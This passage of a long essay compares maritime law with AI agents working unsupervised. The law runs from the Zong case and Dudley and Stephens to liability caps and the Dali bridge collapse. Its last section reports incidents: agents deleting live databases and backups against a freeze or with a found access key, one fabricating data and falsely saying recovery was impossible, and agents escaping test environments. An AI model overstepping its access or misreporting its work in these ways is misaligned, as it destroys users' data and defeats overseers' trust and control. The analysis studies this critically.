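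The evidence of rain seems to have surprised Mansfield, who said he had known nothing about it. Lee denied that anyone had died this way after the rain. Burnard concludes from the testimony that rain certainly fell between 6 and 9 December, and possibly on the 1st, and that the last group died after that rain. He calculates that the water could have lasted on short rations until the rain came. The crew could not have known on 29 November that it would rain, but they could have cut the rations and waited, as Kelsall claimed he had at first urged.

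The judges ordered a new trial, and the rain was only one of their reasons. The owners had pleaded that storms and currents had left the ship "foul and leaky" and delayed it, but the evidence showed that the crew had mistaken one island for another. Mansfield raised this mismatch first. Justice Buller relied on it entirely, reasoning that insurers should not have to pay for a danger the written claim did not mention. The claim was also careless in counting the dead, alleging that sixty people had died of thirst, forty had jumped overboard and the crew had thrown out 150.

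No second trial seems to have taken place, so the owners probably never got their money. But the court did not rule that drowning captives could never be a valid jettison. The owners might well have won if they had pleaded the navigational mistake and it had not rained. Burnard thinks the insurers would probably have paid if the crew had stopped after drowning the first two groups, a claim of £2,880 for 96 deaths.

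The judges did not ask whether the crew had any right to kill, although the insurers' lawyers called the killings murder. Sharp tried to have the crew prosecuted but failed. *The Zong and the Lord Chief Justice* (Krikler, 2007) examines Mansfield's part in the case. According to Burnard, Krikler thinks Mansfield wanted to keep the developing law of marine insurance certain and did not want a murder inquiry to distract from it.

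The prudent-owner test that later judges developed for ships and cargo would not have closed this gap, because the owners of the *Zong* stood to gain from the killings if the insurers paid. The test of apparent necessity would even have helped Lee, because he argued that the crew's fears were reasonable. A stricter test or better evidence might have saved the insurers £3,660, but it would have protected the captives only incidentally, since they were neither the master's principals nor parties to the case.

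The main lesson of the *Zong* for anyone writing emergency rules for an agent is that outsiders need separate rules, which hold even when harming them would benefit the principal. A test based on the principal's benefit can only stop the agent from wasting the principal's own property. If an AI agent's only test is what its user would want, that test gives it no reason to leave a stranger's records or money alone when using them would solve the user's problem.

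### What Parliament changed

Parliament first restricted insurance through the Slave Trade Act 1788, which allowed owners to insure captives only against perils of the sea, piracy, insurrection, capture by the king's enemies, barratry (serious wrongdoing by the master or crew against the owners) and fire. The Act made any other policy void. Owners could still make a claim like Lee's, since he had blamed the sea. A note to *Gregson v Gilbert* cites statutes of 1790 and 1794 that barred insurance recovery for captives thrown overboard, and suggests that the case probably led to them.

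Parliament repeated the ban in *An Act for better regulating the Manner of carrying Slaves* (1799). Slave traders had kept using ordinary marine policies, which listed "Jettisons" among the insured risks, and some people doubted that these policies were still valid. The Act upheld them, but provided that nobody could recover for throwing captives overboard "on any Account whatsoever". Unlike the test Mansfield had described, this rule had no exception for necessity, so evidence of necessity from a captain or his witnesses could not support a claim.

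These provisions removed one reason to kill captives, but they did not recognise a captive's right to live. An owner could still insure against insurrection, and insurers had paid in 1785 for nineteen people killed in a revolt on another ship. In the 1788 Act, Parliament also promised a master £100 and his surgeon £50 if no more than two in every hundred captives died on the voyage. This reward probably did more for the captives than a rule about insurance could, since most deaths on slave ships came from disease.

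Criminal law could also apply. In 1792 prosecutors tried John Kimber, captain of the slave ship *Recovery*, for murdering a captive girl. The jury acquitted him, but the trial established that a slave ship's crew could face a murder charge for killing a captive.

### Killing to survive

*The Queen v. Dudley and Stephens* (1884) concerned the killing of a person whom nobody could call property. After a storm, Thomas Dudley, captain of the yacht *Mignonette*, escaped in an open boat with two other men and a seventeen-year-old boy, Richard Parker. By late July they had eaten nothing for a week and drunk no water for five days. Dudley and one of the other men, Edwin Stephens, killed Parker, who was too weak to resist, and all three men fed on his body. A ship picked them up four days later.

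The jury found that the men would probably have died if they had not eaten Parker, and that he would probably have died before them. On those findings, killing him was the course most likely to leave anyone alive. In a jettison case, similar findings would have supported a strong argument for necessity. The judges nevertheless found Dudley and Stephens guilty of murder. Both were sentenced to death, but the Crown pardoned them and they served only six months, according to the e-lawresources summary of *R v Dudley and Stephens*.

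Lord Coleridge, the Chief Justice, first argued that killing Parker might have been pointless, since the men would have gained nothing by it if a ship had come the next day or if none had come at all. This argument is weak because it leaves out what actually happened. A ship did come, but late enough that, on the jury's findings, the men would otherwise probably have been dead.

Coleridge's better argument was about who decides. He asked, "Who is to be the judge of this sort of necessity?" and how anyone could measure one life against another. If necessity were a defense, the person who stood to benefit would decide that someone else had to die, and in the boat the men had chosen the youngest and weakest. Coleridge also denied that people always had a right, let alone a duty, to preserve their own lives. A captain might have a duty to die for his crew, and the crew for the passengers.

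Coleridge found little support for the defence in earlier law. Francis Bacon had thought that a drowning man could push another off a plank to save himself, but Coleridge said this was no longer law if Bacon meant it as a general rule. An American court had convicted a sailor, Alexander Holmes, of manslaughter after the *William Brown* sank in 1841 and its crew forced twelve passengers out of an overloaded longboat. Coleridge agreed that the sailors had no right to do this, though he found it strange that the court thought they should have chosen the victims by ballot.

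He also cited Sir Matthew Hale, a seventeenth-century judge, who held that even extreme hunger did not excuse stealing food. This seems to conflict with *Mouse's Case*, where danger to life did excuse destroying someone's money. One difference is that Mouse's casket would have gone down with the barge anyway, whereas a baker would have kept his bread if no one had stolen it. But Parker was also likely to die whatever the men did, and this did not help Dudley. An owner loses little when someone destroys goods that are already doomed, but Coleridge would not reason that way about a dying boy.

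### Duties that override the owner's orders

Unlike a ban on killing, modern conventions give a master a duty to help others and protection from an owner who wants the ship to keep to its schedule. They also give him powers that have nothing to do with the owner's profit.

The International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea (SOLAS) forbids the owner, the charterer, the company operating the ship or anyone else to prevent the master from taking a decision that, in his "professional judgement", is necessary to protect life or the marine environment. If he wants to shelter from a storm and the company orders him to press on, the company breaks the rule.

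The International Safety Management Code, which SOLAS makes compulsory for most large commercial ships, requires companies to include the same principle in their own procedures. These must state that the master has "overriding authority" to make decisions about safety and pollution and may ask the company for help. He can therefore point to his employer's own manual when a manager objects. He may still lose his job, though, and a master who expects to be replaced after an expensive delay still has a reason to take risks.

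Coleridge's objection to letting one person judge necessity has less force here. Dudley decided that Parker should die so that he himself could live. A master who slows down to avoid an oil spill usually gains little personally, while his employer pays for the fuel and the lost time. The master keeps this authority even when he can reach the owner, unlike the power to pledge cargo, because it exists to protect people whom the owner might be willing to endanger. The code for autonomous ships has to assign this authority to somebody even if nobody is aboard.

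The 1989 salvage convention applies a similar idea to the marine environment. A salvor's ordinary reward depends on saving property, so he would have little reason to work on a worthless tanker leaking oil. The convention therefore lets him recover his expenses from the shipowner if the ship or its cargo threatened the environment, even when he saves neither.

The duty to rescue goes further, because it can oblige a master to spend his owner's money on strangers. A 1910 convention required him to help anyone in danger of being lost at sea, even an enemy. Article 98 of the United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea (1982) requires every state to impose this duty on masters of ships flying its flag. Masters must also go as fast as they can to people in distress once they learn that help is needed, so far as can reasonably be expected, and must assist the other ship after a collision.

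A master need not attempt a rescue that would seriously endanger his own ship, crew or passengers. Article 98 does not mention late delivery or lost profit as excuses. If he receives a distress call and decides that he cannot go, or that going would be unreasonable or unnecessary, SOLAS requires him to write his reason in the ship's log.

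## Why was the shipowner's liability capped, and what became of the cap?

A master who stole the cargo or rammed another vessel could cause losses far greater than the value of the ship he commanded. Limitation of liability is a shipowner's right to cap what he owes for such losses. For centuries the cap was usually the value of the ship and its freight, so an owner could lose everything he had sent to sea but keep his other property.

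### Giving up the ship

Roman law held whoever appointed a master responsible for what the master did within the scope of that appointment. The sea laws of continental Europe were more lenient toward owners. Under the *Consolato del Mare*, a medieval Mediterranean code, a master could bind the owners personally only if they had given him that power. The French marine Ordonnance of 1681 made owners responsible for the master's acts but discharged them "upon abandonment of their ship and the freight". Justice Story set out these rules in *Pope v. Nickerson*, in the Circuit Court for Massachusetts. He doubted that any countries except England and America had long made owners pay more than the value of the ship and freight.

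Abandonment let the owner decide, after the damage was done, whether to pay for it or hand over the ship and freight. Suppose the ship and freight were worth £4,000. If the master did £1,000 of damage, the owner would pay and keep the ship. If the master did £10,000 of damage, the owner would hand over the ship and freight, and the people harmed would not recover the other £6,000. They would recover nothing if the ship had sunk before earning any freight.

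The Dutch jurist Hugo Grotius gave the classic argument for this rule in *The Rights of War and Peace* (1625). He thought people would be afraid to send ships to sea if they had unlimited liability for what the master did. He pointed out that Holland had not followed the Roman rule and that its trade had flourished.

In early eighteenth-century England, an owner still owed the whole loss. After a merchant sued a shipowner in *Boucher v Lawson* over Portuguese gold that the master had stolen, shipowners petitioned Parliament, which passed the Responsibility of Shipowners Act 1733. The Act capped the owner's liability at the value of the ship and freight if the master or crew stole goods without the owner's "privity or knowledge". In 1813 Parliament extended the cap to collisions caused by careless navigation.

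The cap was a compromise between the shipowner and the merchant, neither of whom could watch the master. An owner in London could not stop a master from stealing in Lisbon. The merchant couldn't either, but it was the owner who had chosen the master. Story's maxim about two innocent people would therefore have put the whole loss on the owner. The Act limited his liability to the amount he had staked on the voyage.

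### What the master could make his owners pay

*Pope v. Nickerson* (1844) shows how the cap fitted with the master's authority. The schooner *Annawan* belonged to eight men of Provincetown, Massachusetts. After a first stay in Bermuda for repairs, it sailed for Philadelphia in February 1841, lost its foremast and had to turn back. The master, Isaiah Atkins, decided that further repairs would cost too much. He sold the schooner and the spoiled fruit, then the sound fruit and the wine, although the cargo's consignees and insurers had written to ask that sound goods be sent on. The schooner sold for too little to cover the bottomry bond, so the lenders took the rest from the cargo money. Atkins kept the remaining $1,800 or so, and the consignees sued the eight owners for the whole cargo.

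Spain, where the merchants had loaded the goods, and Massachusetts, the owners' home state, both capped a shipowner's liability, but Pennsylvania, where the voyage was to end, did not. Story applied Massachusetts law because the question was how much authority the owners had given the master, and they had given it at home. A merchant who trusted the master beyond that authority did so "at his own peril". On this reasoning, the cap was one of the limits on the master's authority to commit his owners, and he could not raise it by sailing to a port with different laws.

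Story applied the cap to only part of what Atkins had done. During the first stay, Atkins had properly sold damaged cargo for $1,029.70 and spent the money on repairs, and the owners had to repay all of it. Story read the Massachusetts statute as protecting owners against a master's wrongs, because it referred to embezzlement and loss, and he thought the owners had authorised lawful borrowing. He also saw a danger in capping ordinary debts. If a shipwreck could wipe out a tradesman's bill, no sensible tradesman would give credit, and masters would have to borrow on bottomry at much higher cost.

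The later sale of the sound goods was a wrong, so the cap did apply. But because the bond was already larger than the schooner's value, the consignees could only pursue Atkins.

The cap could also apply to the shipowner's liability for repairs if they were imprudent enough. In *Stirling v. Nevassa Phosphate Co.* (1872), a Maryland case, the brig *Georgia* was carrying $8,000 worth of guano from the Caribbean to Baltimore. Its master spent $7,599 in gold on repairs at Kingston and another $2,328 at Key West, and pledged the brig, freight and cargo to pay for them. Both parties accepted in their pleadings that no prudent shipowner would have spent so much. The brig and freight did not cover the debt, so the rest came out of the value of the guano, and the guano's owner sued the shipowners to get the money back.

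Judge Stewart held that the master had no power to bind the shipowners beyond the value of the ship and freight for repairs like these. He relied on Taney's reasoning in the case of the *Hope*, which explains why the Liverpool merchants could not recover the price of their copper ore. Taney said that if a master could pledge the cargo and leave the shipowner to reimburse its owner, the master would indirectly have unlimited power over the shipowner's fortune. This is a good reason to protect the shipowner, but the cap left the cargo owner to pay for the master's bad judgment, even though the cargo owner had less control over the master than the shipowner did.

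### How the American cap works

Congress passed its own Limitation of Liability Act in 1851. *The Infamous "Titanic" Law and the Key Bridge Collapse* (Patel, 2025) quotes a House report whose stated aims were to increase the number of American ships and "prevent discouragement to merchants". Parliament had given much the same reason more than a century earlier.

An owner who wants the cap petitions a federal court and puts up security for the value of the ship and its pending freight. All claims must then go to that court. In *Singaporean firm whose ship took down the Baltimore bridge* (Kunzelman and Boone, 2024), a maritime lawyer describes the petition as a routine first step in the process.

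*Without Limits?*, by the law firm Squire Patton Boggs, sets out the two questions the court must decide. The claimants must first prove that negligence or an unseaworthy ship caused the accident. The owner must then prove that he had no "privity or knowledge" of the fault, meaning that he was not involved in it and did not know of it. If he fails, he owes the whole loss. If he succeeds, the claimants share the fund in proportion to their claims, apart from any claims with legal priority. For example, if the fund is $10 million and the proven claims are $60 million, $30 million and $10 million, the claimants receive $6 million, $3 million and $1 million.

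A company knows only what its people know, so the cap often depends on whose knowledge counts as the company's. Squire Patton Boggs cite decisions that count the knowledge of officers, managing agents and supervising employees, including those on shore. The owner therefore keeps the cap when a master makes a mistake at the wheel, but may lose it if a shore manager knew about a broken alarm. An owner who didn't know about a defect may also lose the cap, because according to Patel, courts have generally expected owners to hire a competent crew and to fix any defect that reasonable diligence would have revealed.

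Under *In re Omega Protein*, an owner does not have to take "every possible precaution" to keep the cap. A faulty refrigeration system distracted the crew of the fishing vessel *Gulf Shore*, and the vessel hit an oil platform. The trial court thought the company could have written better procedures for avoiding collisions. It still let the company limit its liability because the crew had made a mistake of navigation, and the appeal court agreed.

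Under the 1851 Act, American courts set the fund by valuing the ship after the accident, so the more damage the ship suffers, the less the owner has to put into the fund. In *Pope*, Story had said that the value should be fixed when the claim arose, so that a later shipwreck would not reduce it.

The *Titanic* is the extreme case. After it sank in 1912, the White Star Line asked an American court to limit its liability to the value of the recovered lifeboats plus money for fares and freight, less than $100,000 in total. The claimants wanted the court to use British law, which already set the limit by tonnage, but the Supreme Court ruled in 1914 that the American Act could apply. Claims came to $16 million, so the fund would have paid less than one cent on the dollar. According to Patel, the company settled for $664,000, or about four cents on the dollar. The line's chairman, J. Bruce Ismay,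 had been aboard, so the claimants could argue that the company knew how fast the ship was going. The risk of losing that argument may be why the company paid several times the value of the fund.

Congress has since added a minimum for death and injury claims, but not for property claims. If the share of the fund available for death and injury claims is less than $420 per ton, the owner of a seagoing ship must raise it to that amount.

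### A cap based on the ship's size

Many other countries follow the Convention on Limitation of Liability for Maritime Claims of 1976, most of them with the higher limits of its 1996 protocol. The convention bases the cap on the ship's tonnage, so damage to the ship does not change it. The limits are set in special drawing rights, a unit that the International Monetary Fund values against a basket of currencies.

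The container ship *Dali* destroyed a bridge in Baltimore in March 2024. Grace Ocean and Synergy Marine's *Petition for Exoneration from or Limitation of Liability* (2024) valued the ship at no more than $90 million before the accident. The companies subtracted $28 million for repairs and $19.5 million for salvage, then added $1.17 million of freight (36 days' hire at $32,500 a day), to reach a proposed liability limit of $43.67 million.

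The petition gives the ship's size as 95,128 gross tons. Under the protocol's current scale, the limit for property claims starts at 1.51 million units for the first 2,000 tons and rises by 604 units for each additional ton up to 30,000, by 453 up to 70,000 and by 302 above that. For the *Dali* this comes to about 44.1 million units, or $58 million at the exchange rate of March 2024. A separate limit for death and injury claims is twice as high.

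| | American Act | Convention and protocol |
|---|---|---|
| Property and other claims | $43.7 million, shared with deaths and injuries | About $58 million |
| Deaths and injuries | A share of the same fund, topped up to $40 million if necessary | About $117 million |
| Most the owner could owe under the cap | About $84 million | About $175 million |

Squire Patton Boggs note that the convention can produce a larger fund than American law, and for the *Dali* it would have been at least twice as large. But most of the difference is in the money for deaths and injuries. The property fund available to Maryland for its lost bridge would have been only about $14 million larger. If the ship had not been damaged, the American fund would have been about $91 million, well above the convention's limit for property. If it had sunk, the American fund would have been close to nothing apart from the top-up,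 while the convention's limits would not have changed.

The convention makes the cap much harder to break in exchange for a more reliable fund. Under article 4, as quoted in the CML CMI Database, the claimant must show that the loss came from the owner's "personal act or omission" and that the owner either intended the loss or acted "recklessly and with knowledge that such loss would probably result". Carelessness in the head office is therefore not enough to break the cap, and the owner does not have to prove his innocence.

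A recent English case shows how hard the cap is to break. In March 2025 the container ship *Solong* ran at full speed into the *Stena Immaculate*, a tanker anchored off the Humber, and one of the *Solong*'s crew died. According to *MS "Solong" Schiffahrtsgesellschaft mbH & Co KG & Anor v Samskip Multimodal* (2026), Captain Motin neither steered away nor slowed down, and a jury convicted him of gross negligence manslaughter. The *Solong*'s owners conceded that he had failed grossly but denied that the failure was theirs. The tanker's owner and charterer argued that the *Solong*'s owners had knowingly let the ship sail with problems that contributed to the collision, as The Maritime Executive's *UK Permits Liabilities Limitation in Solong-Stena Immaculate 2025 Allision* reports. Justice Andrew Baker struck out the challenge in May 2026 and let the owners limit their liability. The convention's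 cap is commonly described as "virtually unbreakable", a phrase that appears in the title of gCaptain's report, *UK Court Upholds Virtually Unbreakable Liability Shield in Solong Stena Immaculate Collision*.

Under the American Act, the *Solong*'s owners would have had to prove that nobody in a responsible position ashore knew, or should have known, of those problems. They might still have succeeded, but probably only after a trial.

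### The *Dali*

On 26 March 2024, the container ship *Dali* lost power twice while leaving Baltimore and drifted into a support of the Francis Scott Key Bridge. The bridge collapsed, killing six men who were repairing the road. Six days later, the ship's Singaporean owner, Grace Ocean, and its manager, Synergy Marine, filed their petition. They denied any fault and asked to pay no more than $43.67 million if they were held liable.

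*Record $2.25 Billion Settlement Reached in Baltimore Key Bridge Collapse Case* (Schuler, 2026) reports estimates of more than $5 billion in total economic damage. If claimants had proved losses of that size and the cap had held, they would have received less than one cent on the dollar, about what the *Titanic* fund would have paid.

Two faults in the ship were relevant to whether the cap would apply. The US National Transportation Safety Board traced the first blackout to a loose signal wire, and the companies could plausibly have said that nobody ashore knew about it. For the second blackout, federal prosecutors alleged that the operators relied on a fuel pump that did not restart automatically after a power failure. This was a greater threat to the companies because managers are much more likely to know how their ship normally gets its fuel than to know about one loose wire.

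In May 2026 prosecutors announced charges against Synergy, a related company and a technical superintendent, the kind of shore employee whose knowledge can remove the cap. Synergy called the allegations inaccurate and said it would fight them, and prosecutors have not charged Grace Ocean, according to the Associated Press's *Judge postpones civil trial over deadly collapse of Baltimore's Key Bridge* (2026).

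The parties also disputed whether Synergy, the ship's manager, could use the cap. The Act protects owners, and a manager qualifies only if it controls the ship so fully that it is in effect the acting owner. Synergy supplied the crew, stores, maintenance and repairs. Judge James Bredar, of the federal court in Maryland, refused to decide whether Synergy qualified without a trial because the facts were contested.

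The companies meanwhile settled with one claimant after another:

- They agreed in October 2024 to pay the United States $102 million, mainly for clearing the channel.
- They reached a settlement of $2.25 billion with Maryland in April 2026 and completed it on 12 May.
- They settled the remaining claims over the six deaths in the last week of May, for sums that nobody has disclosed.

The payment to Maryland alone was more than fifty times the cap. The sum depended partly on what the companies could pay, so it doesn't prove that they expected to lose on privity or knowledge, though they had good reason to worry. In *Attorney General Brown Announces Final Settlement with Owners and Operators* (2026), the Maryland Attorney General's Office explains that the state examined the companies' resources, including their insurance limits, and concluded that it could not recover more from them. Maryland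 kept its claims against the shipbuilder, Hyundai Heavy Industries.

A trial on the cap was due to begin on 1 June 2026 and last about five weeks. Bredar postponed it indefinitely that morning, saying he was "highly frustrated" by the late settlements. By then the parties had settled or dropped all but 11 of the 54 original claims. According to The Maritime Executive's *Dali Civil Trial Delayed to Consider Legal Issue After Most Claims Settle* (2026), lawyers for the city and county of Baltimore wanted the delay, arguing that a criminal conviction would prove that the companies could not use the cap.

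On 25 August Bredar dismissed most of the remaining claims on a different ground. In *Robins Dry Dock* (1927), the Supreme Court had refused to let people recover lost profits when an accident damaged somebody else's property. Longshoremen who lost work, a sugar refiner and a shipping line that could not reach its berth therefore got nothing. The surviving claims were the city's for a water main under the river, the county's for its waterways and shoreline, and four for damaged cargo (Simpson 2026, *Judge Throws Out Bulk of Economic Claims Over Baltimore Bridge Tragedy*). Some claimants had asked Bredar to rule on the cap first, but he said this was unnecessary.

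As of early December 2026, no court appears to have decided whether Grace Ocean and Synergy could limit their liability, and none may need to if the surviving claims also settle. The *Dali* case is therefore weak evidence of how the 1851 Act applies to a modern shipping company. It is better evidence of how the cap affects bargaining, because Maryland had to negotiate knowing that it might receive only a share of $43.67 million.

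The dismissed claims also show that a cap is only one way to limit liability. A longshoreman who lost a month's wages would have recovered nothing under *Robins* even if the companies had known about every fault on the ship.

### Is there still a good reason for a cap?

The argument from distance has weakened most. An owner in 1733 could not supervise a master in Lisbon, but a manager in Singapore can now telephone the bridge of a ship in Baltimore. The American rule partly adjusts by itself, much as the duty to ask first became stricter when the telegraph arrived. The more an owner hears from the ship, the harder it is for him to prove that he knew nothing. The convention adjusts much less, because an owner can know a lot about a ship's problems without knowing that a loss will probably result.

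Grotius's argument about investment is also much weaker now. The eight owners of the *Annawan* could have lost their savings if Atkins had sunk somebody else's ship. Today an investor in a company can lose no more than he paid for his shares. Squire Patton Boggs explain that a commercial ship often belongs to a company created only to own it. Without a cap, people harmed by such a ship could usually recover little more than the ship itself and whatever its insurance paid. So the cap often protects the insurer more than the investor.

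Insurance is therefore the best remaining argument for the cap. An insurer can price a risk more easily if it knows the most it will have to pay, and Squire Patton Boggs note that the cap gives insurers a baseline for their rates and influences freight charges. Proposals to cap liability for AI, or to extend limitation to ships with nobody aboard, rely on a similar argument. But the argument supports a cap near the amount insurers can cover. The *Dali*'s insurance evidently covered billions of dollars, so a cap of $43.67 million was far lower than it needed to be for the ship to be insurable.

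The strongest objection to the cap concerns people who had no dealings with the ship. *Boucher v Lawson* was about a merchant's gold, and a merchant could choose his ship, insure his goods and perhaps pay lower freight because of the cap. The men on the bridge could do none of this. The convention's separate fund for deaths and injuries partly answers the objection, but that fund is also limited, and the owner loses the cap only for the worst misconduct.

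Congress has usually responded to particular disasters. In 2022 it removed the cap for certain small passenger vessels, after the dive boat *Conception* burned off California in 2019, killing 34 people. A bill introduced after the *Dali* accident would have raised the limit for foreign ships to up to ten times the present value, but left it unchanged for American ones. For the *Dali*, the maximum would have been roughly $437 million, less than a fifth of what Maryland received. Treating foreign and American ships differently is hard to justify, since a bridge worker is no better able to protect himself from an American ship than from a foreign one.

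## What do AI agents do when no one is there to answer?

Judges learned what a shipmaster had done abroad from letters, surveys and sworn testimony, much of it from people with money at stake. Evidence about AI agents comes from benchmark results, usage logs and news reports of accidents. Most of the detailed figures come from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and the programming agent Claude Code, so they mainly describe one company's customers and software work.

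### How long agents work alone

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, measures how difficult a task an agent can finish. It pays skilled people to do each task, records how long they take, and fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time. The agent's 50 per cent time horizon is the human time at which that predicted chance is one half. This horizon was about an hour in March 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that by November 2026 public models reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months.

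This does not mean that anyone can safely leave an agent alone for 27 hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the horizon measures difficulty in human working time, and that agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. Nor does an agent have an even chance of success on every task at its horizon. GPT-5, whose horizon was about two and a quarter hours, succeeded every time on about a third of tasks of roughly that length, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A user therefore can't tell from the horizon whether a particular job is one that the agent always gets wrong.

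Agents do worse on real work than on benchmarks, which are usually tidier. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) studied agents doing research inside the company. They finished 46 per cent of the delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) looked at how long a task can be if agents are to complete it 80 per cent of the time. He extrapolated 26.7 hours from METR's chart, 133 times his estimate of about twelve minutes from OpenAI's data. Some of the delegated tasks may have been impossible for anyone, which would make the agents look worse than they are. But a person about to go to bed and leave an agent working should care more about the length of task it completes 80 per cent of the time than the length it completes half the time,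 and even at 80 per cent, one task in five fails.

A decision in an emergency also differs from most of METR's tasks because no program can check it. A master with wet cotton had to decide whether to sell it or wait, and judges could still disagree about the right answer years later. METR has begun to test judgment, and AI models do worse at it. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the model-designed evaluations useful, and that models scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. The newest models are getting better at designing evaluations, moving from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier to "borderline above the bar".

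Most people have let agents work for much shorter stretches than the benchmarks would suggest. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) timed how long Claude Code worked before it finished, asked a question or was interrupted. The median was about 45 seconds. In early January 2026, only one stretch in a thousand lasted more than 45 minutes, up from a threshold of under 25 minutes in late September 2025. These figures are old for such a fast-moving field and cover only sessions with a user at the keyboard. By August, the self-driving company Nuro was running research agents overnight and reviewing their work in the morning.

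### Do people read the questions?

An agent's permission settings determine when it has to ask. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) explains that, by default, Claude Code used to ask for approval before every file change and command. Users could write rules to let some commands through, or turn the prompts off. In March 2026 Anthropic added "auto mode", in which a separate AI model called a classifier reviews the riskier actions in the user's place. Reading files and editing those inside the project need no review. In August auto mode became the default for new sessions on most individual and team plans. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has a similar Auto-review mode and a Full Access mode.

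Anthropic made auto mode the default in Claude Code largely because people seemed to have stopped reading the approval prompts. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97 per cent of them. This alone doesn't prove carelessness, since most commands are harmless. But the same users rejected 39 per cent of Claude's plans, so they were willing to object when they had something worth reading. About half of those who ran Claude Code from the command line had set up rules to approve some commands automatically, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the prompts switched off.

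Anthropic also paid for an experiment in which 1,053 professional testers worked on code in an environment built for the study, without knowing what the study was measuring. In each session, the researchers replaced one permission prompt with a plainly dangerous command, which did nothing if approved. They then gave the same commands to the classifier.

| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it |
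|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

The testers caught 13.6 per cent of the commands, while the classifier caught 89 per cent. The testers had no code of their own to lose, which probably made them less careful than a programmer at work, but that doesn't easily explain why their refusal rate fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after fifty or more prompts. The programmer Simon Willison, who had no part in the study, found the basic result convincing. But in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), he pointed out that the classifier still let 11 per cent through, and he wanted more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims about resisting malicious instructions.

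The experiment exposes an assumption English judges made in requiring masters to ask first: that the owner would think about the question. A telegram from St Thomas to Rio cost more than five dollars in gold a word, so nobody sent one about trifles, and the owner could tell from the price alone that it mattered. An agent's questions cost almost nothing to send. A shipowner who received fifty telegrams in a morning would probably have started approving them unread.

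Experienced users seem to rely less on approving each action and more on watching the agent. In Anthropic's February figures, people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run with full automatic approval about 20 per cent of the time, and people with around 750 sessions did so more than 40 per cent of the time. The experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for the newer users. Anthropic reads this as active supervision, and it may well be, but a user can only interrupt damage that he notices before it is done.

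### Agents that destroyed their users' data

#### Replit, July 2025

Jason Lemkin, who runs the business community SaaStr, was building an app with an agent on the programming platform Replit. He had told it not to change any code without permission, according to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database* (2025). SFist (2025) reported that the agent was also under a freeze on changes and had orders to "always show all proposed changes before implementing". On the ninth day, Lemkin found that it had deleted his live database. The deletion removed data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, according to Fortune (2025).

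The agent could easily have asked Lemkin, who was giving it instructions in a running conversation, and nothing in these accounts suggests that waiting for his answer would have done any harm. He was easier to reach than the merchant in Sir John Coleridge's hypothetical, who lived near the port and had a reliable postal service.

By Lemkin's account, the agent afterwards fabricated reports and user data and told him that recovery was impossible. Replit did recover the data, according to an article reproduced in *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*. If Lemkin had believed the agent and given up, the data could have been lost permanently.

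When Lemkin pressed it, the agent admitted acting without permission, said that it had "panicked" and called the deletion a "catastrophic failure of judgment". Many headlines repeated these statements, but they are poor evidence of why the agent acted, because a language model explaining itself to an angry user can produce a plausible story whether or not it is true. Tom's Hardware reports that before the deletion Lemkin had already found lies or half-truths in an apology the agent wrote at his request. Courts gave a master's sworn protest less weight than an independent survey for much the same reason.

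#### PocketOS, April 2026

An agent made by Cursor, running on a Claude Opus model, was doing a routine task for a startup called PocketOS. Smith (2026) says in *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds* that the agent came across an access key in the startup's code, used it to reach the live database and deleted the database. It then deleted the backups. Mallett (2026) says in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database* that the agent apologised afterwards.

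The key made the deletion possible but did not authorise it. Maritime law was clear about this distinction. A master could physically sell the cargo in his hold at any port, but having it there gave him no right to do so. But a buyer in Port-au-Prince could at least ask why the master was selling, whereas the database apparently accepted commands from anyone who held the key.

This took nine seconds, too little time for anyone watching to stop it. TechRadar's *'Do not let programs run commands on your machine'* reported that, in another case, Claude Code allegedly deleted 48,000 files in 103 seconds. Messages may now be nearly instant, but a person still needs time to read one and think, so an agent has to ask before it begins an act that can't be undone.

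#### A live database and a television season

In July 2026 an agent running on Claude Opus 5 destroyed a developer's live database because it mistook the database for a test copy. The headline of Antipov (2026), *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* ("The database is destroyed. I am to blame"), comes from the agent's report. Backups restored only part of the data. This agent was much more honest than Replit's, and there is no sign that it knowingly disobeyed anyone. A rule requiring it to ask before touching live data might not have helped, because it didn't know the data was live. Any rule that an agent applies for itself, including a rule about emergencies, has this weakness.

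The case closest to a ship out of reach came in October, when an agent reportedly wiped the finished edit of a Swedish reality competition show weeks before its release (Landymore, 2026, *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show*). According to Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release*, the agent had access to the production server, nobody was supervising it, and months of work were lost.

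The rate of such accidents is hard to estimate. Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* counts 188 cases in which agents did damage with no attacker involved, but Cyera sells data security, so it has a commercial interest in the problem, and its count can't give a rate without the number of uneventful runs. Anthropic's February study gives a rough sense of scale. Only 0.8 per cent of the nearly one million actions it sampled from business customers' software appeared irreversible, but that is still about 8,000 actions. Sending an email to a customer counted as irreversible.

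Anthropic and OpenAI also disclosed in 2026 that agents had escaped the companies' test environments. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) points to OpenAI's report of one such breach, which reached the company's own infrastructure in July. These cases raise a different worry from the deleted databases because the agents obtained access that nobody had meant them to have, whereas Lemkin had given his agent the access it misused.

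### Do agents ask at the right moments?

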